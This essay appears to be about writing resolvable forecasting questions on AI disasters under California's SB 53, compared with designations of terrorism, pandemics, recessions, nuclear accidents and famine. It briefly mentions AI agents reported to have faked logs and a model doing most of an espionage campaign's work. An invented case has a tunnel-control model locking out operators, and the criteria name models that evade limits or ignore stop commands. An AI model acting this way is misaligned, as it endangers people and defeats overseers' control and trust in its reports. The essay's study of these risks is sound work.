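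France's nuclear safety authority publicly rated the accident level 6 within days, so outsiders with less information were closer to the final rating than the official body was. A question based on the official rating at the end of March would have resolved to 5. Early ratings on the scale are explicitly provisional, so a question writer can ask for the final rating instead.

### Famine without data, and a formula without judges

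UN agencies, aid organisations and governments share a system called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification. It classifies an area as in famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Independent experts review the evidence before anyone announces a famine.

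The criteria for declaring famine are precise, but one of them counts deaths, so a famine can't be declared until many people have died. The UN declared famine in parts of Somalia on 20 July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people died in the crisis, by most accounts around half of them before the declaration.

Applying the criteria also requires data. In 2021 analysts estimated that about 350,000 people in and around Ethiopia's Tigray region faced catastrophic hunger, but war kept them from collecting the surveys that a famine classification requires, and no classification followed. A forecaster could not have told from the missing classification whether Tigray had escaped famine. An AI-assisted attack could similarly go unclassified if the developer has deleted its logs.

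The World Bank went further and replaced expert judgment with a formula. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. If an outbreak met the formula, buyers would lose some or all of their money so that it could go to poor countries. A modelling firm compared published case and death counts with the formula. Among other things, the outbreak had to have lasted 12 weeks and caused at least 20 deaths in a second country.

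The firm confirmed in mid-April 2020 that Covid-19 met the conditions, which let the bank release about $196 million. This was 11 weeks after WHO had declared an emergency, and critics complained that poor countries needed the money in February. The conditions worked even worse for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Congo in 2018. It killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few of them died in any neighbouring country.

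The modelling firm had no room for bias because it only applied a formula. All of the judgement had gone into that formula years earlier, before anyone knew which outbreaks it would have to cover. SB 53's "more than 50" and "single incident" criteria carry the same risk of fitting later events poorly.

### Britain's grades for cyberattacks

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that began work in February 2025 with the support of the insurance industry, grades cyber events in Britain from 1 to 5 based on the estimated financial loss and the number of organisations affected. This is close to what someone forecasting AI incidents wants, because the grade measures the size of an event rather than whether a company broke a rule.

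In June 2025 the centre placed that spring's attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in category 2, with losses of between £270 million and £440 million. It treated them as a single event because they happened close together, used similar methods and had the same claimed attacker. California's legislature did not define "a single incident", which leaves open when related events count as one. The centre left out an attack on Harrods in the same period because it had too little information. In October 2025, about seven weeks after hackers stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, it put that attack in category 3 and estimated the loss at £1.9 billion.

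The centre's figures include lost business, which might not count under SB 53. Its grades don't depend on whether the attackers used AI, so a forecaster could use them to judge an attack's size but would need other evidence of its cause. No law requires the centre to grade anything, and it could close if its funding ran out.

| Designation | Who decides | Criteria | Discretion | Delay | Where the label and the event parted |
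|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified act of terrorism, US | Treasury Secretary | Intent to coerce; at least $5 million of insured losses | Wide, since nothing forces a review | No public decision on Boston | Boston bombing, 2013 |
| International health emergency | WHO Director-General, with a committee's advice | Extraordinary event, international spread, need for coordination | Wide | 8 days from the first meeting, for Covid-19 | 23 January 2020, when WHO declined to declare one |
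| Recession, US | NBER committee | Depth, spread and duration | Wide | 4 to 12 months for the start, 8 to 21 for the end | 2020, when the recession ended before the announcement |
| Nuclear event level | Regulator of the country concerned | Mainly the release, exposure and failures of safety systems | Moderate | 32 days to Fukushima's final level | March 2011, when the rating was 4 and then 5 |
| Famine | Analysts and a review committee | Three numerical thresholds | Small if the data exist | Often months | Tigray, 2021 |
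| Pandemic bond payout | Modelling firm | Formula | None | At least 12 weeks | Ebola in the Congo, 2018 to 2020 |
| Cyber event category, Britain | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Loss and number of organisations | Moderate | About seven or eight weeks | Harrods, 2025 |

### Five features of a usable designation

A designation is easiest to use when a standing body makes it, because forecasters can study the body's past decisions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* lists every statement since 1979, so anyone can work out the usual delay between a peak or trough and its announcement. A panel assembled after a disaster has no record, and its members may not be known when the question opens.

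The body should also have a **duty to decide** and to say so publicly when the answer is no. Under the health regulations, the Director-General "shall determine" whether an event is an emergency. Treasury has no comparable duty to announce an answer. As a result, the Boston press ran a correction, and businesses didn't know whether their insurers would pay.

Published criteria let forecasters predict a decision from the facts. Numerical thresholds help, but they don't guarantee a sensible result, as the pandemic bonds showed. NBER can use a loose definition because it explains its reasoning and has applied the definition for decades. A new body's decisions would be much harder to forecast if its criteria were equally loose.

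With a **deadline**, the platform knows how long to wait. Britain's terrorism insurance scheme has the clearest deadline of the arrangements above, but its 21 days run from the administrator's request rather than from the attack. The health regulations give WHO and the affected country 48 hours to agree on whether there is an emergency, after which WHO turns to its committee, but they set no limit for the whole process. Where there is no deadline, a long and regular record is the next best guide.

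Finally, the body needs a **revision rule**. Fukushima's rating moved from 4 to 5 to 7 in a month, so a question that didn't say which rating counted could have resolved three ways. NBER rarely has to revise its recession dates because it waits before announcing them, and the American terrorism insurance law makes a certification decision final. Either approach suits a forecaster, but a body that changes its answers without having said that it might causes problems.

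None of the seven has all five features. WHO comes closest. It lacks only a firm deadline, and it publishes its committee's reasons within hours or days. Treasury has a standing office and clear criteria, but its designation is still nearly useless for forecasting terrorism.

### How the AI regulators measure up

The AI laws do not require any authority to announce that a particular event was a critical safety incident or a serious incident. Most of these laws have the other features only in part.

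| Feature | Cal OES | New York's new office | EU authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing body | Yes | Yes, once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes: national authorities and the AI Office |
| Duty to decide in public | No; it reviews reports | No | No; national authorities tell the Commission, not the public |
| Published criteria | The statute, without an official interpretation | The statute | The Act, with guidance still in draft |
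| Deadline | Only for the yearly report | Only for the yearly report | Seven days for a national authority to act on a report, none for a public finding |
| Revision rule | Developers may amend reports; no rule for correcting a total | Same as Cal OES | Companies may complete reports later; no required public total to correct |

California's position after the Hugging Face break-in was much like Treasury's after the Boston Marathon bombing. An official said at a hearing that OpenAI had not met the threshold, but did not say which part of the test it had failed. In Treasury's case, outsiders could at least check the figures they eventually learned, $2.1 million against a threshold of $5 million.

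The EU is closer to having official designations of serious incidents than it appears. When a national authority notifies the Commission of a serious incident, it has in effect classified the event, and that decision is already on file. If the Commission published even a brief list of these notices, with the date and type of harm for each, forecasters would have something like a designation. California would have to do more, because its anonymised yearly report need not show which events qualified.

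A duty to decide would affect regulators as well as forecasters. Cal OES would need staff who can judge whether a model deceived its developer, and some developers might report less if they expected a public decision. A deadline could also force a decision before the evidence was available. METR's report that OpenAI's agents had faked logs came 16 days after the official's remark. A provisional finding that the agency could revise within a year would suit such cases better than a final one.

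### Do designators bend to the consequences?

Official designations affect where money goes and embarrass governments, so a body may withhold one even when the label fits. If so, a forecaster who considers only the facts of the event will consistently overestimate the chance of a designation.

WHO provides some evidence that the consequences of a designation influence whether officials make it. Members of the coronavirus committee mentioned the restrictive nature of the emergency label as a reason to wait. When the committee changed its mind, it asked people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". Affected countries also have a formal role, because the Director-General has to consult them. But the committee had real uncertainty about how far the virus was spreading, and the Ebola declaration of 2026 came quickly even though it concerned two governments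 with much to lose.

The regulator that rated the Fukushima accident belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its early ratings were too low. That fits the objection well, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that officials had lost electricity, instruments and access to the reactors and couldn't estimate the release until April.

Governments have interfered with famine classification. Ethiopia's government rejected the 2021 analysis of Tigray, and Sudan's withdrew from the classification system in December 2024 while experts were examining famine there. Neither had to corrupt the experts, because a government that controls access to an area can prevent data collection there.

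Treasury could not have certified the Boston bombing because the losses were below the legal minimum, so the case is a weaker example than people often assume of consequences influencing an official designation. Certification would have had large and uneven effects, since insurers would have paid customers with terrorism cover and could have refused those without it. One lawyer quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* called the lack of certification a win for policyholders, particularly small businesses. These effects may explain why Treasury said nothing, although GAO's account points at least as much to a procedure that never required an announcement.

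NBER has the cleanest record, and its decisions also have the fewest consequences. Announcing that a recession began eight months ago doesn't release funds or oblige anyone to act, and investors have usually recognized the recession already.

An official finding under SB 53 would be at the other end. If Cal OES announced that an event was a critical safety incident and the large developer responsible had not reported it, the announcement would come close to accusing the company of breaking the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Cal OES also relies on these companies for voluntary information and is part of the governor's office. It could honestly prefer a narrow reading in doubtful cases. It is therefore likely to find fewer critical safety incidents than a neutral reader of the statute would, and the gap is likely to be widest in ambiguous cases, such as deception, where it would be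 hard to show that the agency was wrong.

A private body like the Cyber Monitoring Centre has less reason to withhold a grade, because a grade isn't an accusation. That could change if insurers wrote the grades into their contracts. A move from category 3 to category 4 might then decide who pays for an attack, and the centre would face the same pressures as Treasury.

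## How can a usable question be written from these laws?

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking a question with the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future, and asks whether that person could say for certain how it resolves. The question *Will an AI catastrophe as defined in SB 53 occur before 2030?* fails this test because the law doesn't define an "AI catastrophe".

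The writer should fix this before the question opens. Metaculus strongly discourages later changes because they can affect forecasts that people have already made.

### From a risk to an event

Much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is worth copying, including the single-incident requirement, the casualty and damage thresholds, and the list of qualifying model actions. The main change is to replace the "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident with the incident itself, so that a disaster nobody foresaw would also count.

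The wording copied from the statute needs definitions that the statute lacks. The question can treat harms as one incident if the same action or malfunction caused them and they began within the same 30 days. A corrupted software update that reaches 30 companies is then one incident, while 30 separate break-ins over six weeks count as 30 incidents. An injury can count as serious if it keeps the victim in hospital for at least 24 hours or causes permanent disability. Other rules would be just as reasonable, but forecasters need to know which ones apply.

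The question keeps SB 53's figures to track the law, although a series of death thresholds would measure severity better. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* describes inflation-adjusted amounts of money as generally preferable when a question resolves ten or more years ahead. This question covers only three years of events, and 3 percent annual inflation would reduce the value of $1 billion by less than 9 percent in that time, so the figure does not need adjusting.

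### Which conditions to keep

The question should omit the computing threshold, since outsiders often can't check whether a model meets it and smaller models can do serious harm. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models but doesn't require them to. The question can therefore cover general-purpose models of any size. It still excludes narrow systems, such as hospital dosing software, because including them would add a very different set of accidents.

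SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A forecaster has a different reason to exclude war, because it could resolve the question without revealing much about AI accidents or terrorism. *Best practices for question writing* calls this a "trivial pathway". On a Manifold question about whether people will blame AI for 1,000 deaths, a commenter pointed to AI weapons in Ukraine. The question's creator also ruled that deaths from self-driving cars could add up over the years toward the total, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Excluding armed conflict and requiring a single incident avoids both problems.

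### How much did the AI matter?

A resolver can't tell from the phrase "materially contribute" what to measure. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked about attacks that used large language models "in some important way". It resolved No at the end of 2024, with the community forecast below 1 percent, so resolvers probably never had to apply that wording to a hard case. The Chinese espionage campaign, in which a model carried out most of the work, would have been a hard case.

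A stricter test requires the AI to be the primary cause. For example, Manifold's copy of Carlini's question counts deaths from the collapse of a bridge that an AI system designed and no human reviewed. This test works for accidents but excludes most attacks, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot is still primarily at fault.

The best option is a "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without AI. *Probability of AI caused disaster* describes a Metaculus question on near-extinction that uses such a test. The resolver should imagine that no general-purpose AI model was involved. If the resolver removes only one particular chatbot, the attacker would use a rival's, and no model would ever count as making a difference.

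The test also needs a time limit, because an attacker might have succeeded later without help. With a limit of 12 months, a model that saved a skilled group three months doesn't count. This is stricter than SB 53, which might treat the saving as a material contribution. The test also makes the exclusion for publicly available information unnecessary, because a poisoner who could easily have used a library book would probably have carried out the attack anyway.

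### Evidence and silence

The criteria should rank sources, with court findings and official investigations first and news reports last. A higher-ranked source should override a lower one only on the points it decides, because a guilty plea that doesn't mention AI is no evidence that AI was unimportant. The criteria should also say that the question is about whether the event happened, since a reader might otherwise think the list of sources makes an official announcement necessary.

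Incidents must begin before 2030, but evidence can appear until the end of 2031. That leaves time for an investigation as slow as the one into Uber's fatal crash, though not for most trials.

Unlike the earlier question about the first Cal OES report, this one has to resolve No if no document reports a disaster, because nobody will publish a document saying that none happened. Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment. Under this rule, forecasters must lower their estimates to allow for disasters that are never reported.

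### The final wording

The first wording was:

> *Will an AI catastrophe as defined in SB 53 occur before 2030?*

The final wording is:

> *Will a general-purpose AI model play a decisive part in a single incident, of a kind that SB 53 lists, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage before January 1, 2030?*
>
> This question resolves Yes if an incident that begins on or after January 1, 2027 and before January 1, 2030 (UTC) meets conditions 1 to 4. No authority needs to have announced the incident. The conditions adapt California's Senate Bill 53 (Chapter 138, approved September 29, 2025). Later amendments and court rulings do not change them.
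>
> 1. **Harm.** The incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in total, or causes more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property. An injury is serious if it keeps someone in hospital for at least 24 hours or causes permanent disability. Lost sales and falls in share prices do not count. Harms belong to one incident if the same action or malfunction caused them and they began within the same 30 days.
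> 2. **Conduct.** A general-purpose AI model of any size did at least one of the following:
>    - gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, including a poison for use against people;
>    - carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, when no person had approved the specific steps that caused the harm;
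>    - bypassed a technical limit on its actions, or kept acting after its developer or user tried to stop it.
> 3. **Cause.** If no general-purpose AI model had taken part, the incident would probably not have reached either threshold, then or within the next 12 months.
> 4. **War.** The incident was not an act by armed forces in an armed conflict.
> 5. **Evidence.** Only evidence published before January 1, 2032 counts. In order of priority, the sources are court findings and official investigations; admissions by the developer; reports by independent investigators with access to the records; and consistent reports from at least two major news organisations. Complaints, criminal charges and the opening of an inquiry are not evidence of cause. The size of a loss is the median of the estimates by official bodies, insurers, independent analysts and the victims' published accounts, with any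 range counted as its midpoint.
> 6. **Doubt.** If an incident meets condition 1 and a listed source says that a model took part, but the sources do not settle conditions 2 and 3, a panel of five people, named before the question opens, will vote. Three matching votes decide. Without them, the question is annulled. In all other cases where the evidence does not show that an incident qualifies, the question resolves No.

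The headline is long because Metaculus' checklist advises against headlines that are stronger or weaker than the criteria. "AI catastrophe" would be too strong for an incident that puts 51 people in hospital and kills nobody. The chapter number, which comes from the California Legislature's official print, distinguishes this law from the other California laws called SB 53.

Metaculus might still hesitate to publish the question, because its guidelines discourage questions that could reward someone for a harmful act. The guidelines make exceptions for matters of wide public interest, and a question about chemical attacks would need one. Resolving the question might also take more than the usual limit of 15 minutes of staff time, but only if an event occurs that could plausibly meet the criteria.

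### Two companion questions

The first companion question is *Will a developer report an incident that meets conditions 1 to 4 to an authority under SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or Article 55 of the EU AI Act?* It resolves Yes if the developer, an authority or a court document confirms the report before January 1, 2032, and No otherwise. Because reports are confidential, the answer depends on both whether a developer files one and whether anyone discloses it.

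The second question is, *Will a court or an official investigation find, before January 1, 2032, that a general-purpose AI model contributed to an incident that meets conditions 1 to 4?* A settlement without an admission doesn't count.

Both questions should include the four conditions in full. Metaculus advises against making one question depend on another, because readers skip the linked criteria and misunderstand them.

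Since both companions require a qualifying incident, neither should get a higher probability than the event question. Within that limit, the gaps between the three forecasts are informative. Here are two invented forecasters:

| Question | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 4% | 30% |
| Someone confirms a developer's report | 3% | 12% |
| A court or official investigation makes a finding | 3% | 3% |

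They agree exactly on the finding question, but for different reasons. The first thinks a qualifying incident is unlikely and that officials would identify the AI's role three times in four (3 / 4). The second thinks an incident is much more likely but that officials would identify the AI's role only one time in ten (3 / 30). The last row alone doesn't show this disagreement about AI.

The same reading applies to changes over time. If the forecast for the finding doubles while the forecast for the event stays the same, forecasters now expect better or faster investigations, but their view of the danger hasn't changed.

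### Three invented cases

**A cyberattack with disputed losses.** In 2028, criminals tell a frontier model to steal from a payments company and let it choose its methods. It corrupts a software update that 400 businesses install. The victims record $0.8 billion of repairs and stolen money in their accounts, federal investigators estimate $1.1 billion, and an insurers' group estimates $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion, with a midpoint of $1.2 billion. Plaintiffs sue for $3 billion, including lost sales.

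The lawsuit doesn't count. The median of the other three figures is $1.1 billion, so the question resolves Yes, provided that the criminals couldn't have done this alone within a year. If the federal estimate came out after the evidence deadline, the median of the remaining two would be exactly $1 billion and the question would resolve No. The rule always produces an answer, but in a close case that answer can depend on when an estimate is published.

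**A poisoning in which the model's help is disputed.** In 2029, a laboratory technician poisons drinks at a festival, killing three people and putting 58 in hospital for several days. She had spent eight months failing to make the poison, then succeeded three weeks after turning to a chatbot. Police recover half of her conversations with it. The developer confirms that the conversations took place but says a standard textbook contains the same advice. The technician pleads guilty, and the plea doesn't mention AI.

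No source establishes the cause, so the panel votes on whether she would have succeeded within another year with the textbook alone. Her eight months of failure suggest she would not have. Under SB 53, the test would instead be whether the textbook's advice was "substantially similar", even if she would never have opened it.

**A harmful model below the computing threshold.** A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations controls the ventilation in a road tunnel. During a fire, it locks out operators trying to take over, and smoke kills 54 people. Official investigators conclude that most of the victims would have escaped if the operators had controlled the fans. The question resolves Yes, although the model was trained with too little computing to fall under the American laws or the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

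| Case | Event | Report | Finding | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, if the developer announces its report and investigators name the model | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because the Act doesn't say whose estimate counts |
| Poisoning, if the developer files nothing | Probably Yes, by the panel's vote | No | No | Unclear, because of the textbook |
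| Tunnel fire | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A writer can measure how much the computing threshold leaves out by asking the event question with and without the threshold and taking the difference between the forecasts.

### Who should decide the close calls?

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), also known as the Long List of AI Questions, had already proposed a panel, called a "resolution council", that could use its own judgement on questions with no other resolution source. One of its questions is how much China's government will spend on training AI models. Beijing is unlikely to publish that figure, so the council's best estimate may be the only possible answer. After a disaster, investigators and courts usually publish something, so a panel should decide only what they leave unresolved.

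Lawmakers face a similar choice. *Systematizing epistemics* distinguishes between writing the details in advance and stating principles, with a procedure for deciding the details later. The final wording sets the details for casualties and losses in advance, because people can count them. It uses a principle and a procedure for the AI's role, because nobody can foresee every case.

A panel of five is better than a single judge only if its members think independently. If each has a 70 percent chance of judging a case correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. In practice the gain will be smaller, because members will read the same incomplete logs and make some of the same mistakes. Judging the poisoning requires knowledge of toxicology and of what the technician could do unaided, so a panel of only AI researchers would be a poor choice for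 that case. Members also shouldn't work for the developers they might have to judge.

The platform's rules limit what a panel can do. Metaculus reserves its own Resolution Councils for questions that might be among the top 1 percent in impact, and it can replace unavailable members, so forecasters can't be sure who will vote in 2032. Metaculus' *Rules for Competitions* also give the company sole discretion over the final resolution. On Manifold, the question's creator has more power. Manifold advises moderators to leave a resolution alone if it is defensible, "even if poorly", so the creator's reputation may matter as much as the panel's.

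Another way to handle a split vote is to settle the question at a probability, such as 75 percent Yes, which Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends for ambiguous outcomes. A panel divided three to two on the poisoning could settle the question at 60 percent, which would preserve some of the information that a plain Yes or an annulment loses.

A question can instead rely on officials' public statements. In a workshop with about 20 participants, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Heads of state, cabinet members and national security advisers all qualify. Checking for such a statement takes minutes and doesn't require counting victims.

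Officials often express concern about events that hurt nobody, and may stay silent about a disaster that embarrasses their government. Metaculus' checklist now advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure choose vague language. A statement of concern could help a panel decide which incidents deserve attention, but it is a poor measure of their severity.

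### Statutory wording or purpose-written criteria?

The best argument for statutory wording is that it is relevant to lawmakers. A legislator deciding whether to amend SB 53 can use a forecast about the events the law lists, but would first have to work out how a forecast about a disaster defined by a platform user relates to the law.

The other argument for using legal definitions is that existing questions differ so much in wording that their probabilities are hard to compare. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found that Manifold traders gave a 32 percent chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030. That was higher than their estimate for a disaster with only 100,000 deaths before 2029, probably because the first question also counted financial damage and human misuse of AI. If several platforms used the same legal text, their forecasts would no longer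 differ because of wording.

The final wording gives up part of both advantages. It keeps SB 53's thresholds and list of conduct but changes the causation test and drops the computing threshold, so a forecast on this question doesn't give the probability of a critical safety incident as the law defines it. A writer who needs an exact match with the law has to copy the statute's words and accept that more questions will be annulled.

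Purpose-written criteria are better for a forecaster who mainly wants to know how much harm AI will do. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* accepts a proxy if it is closely tied to what the writer cares about, but condition 2 is a weak proxy for harm because it excludes the ransomware gang and chemical plant examples. Deleting condition 2 would include both cases, but the headline would then have to stop referring to SB 53.
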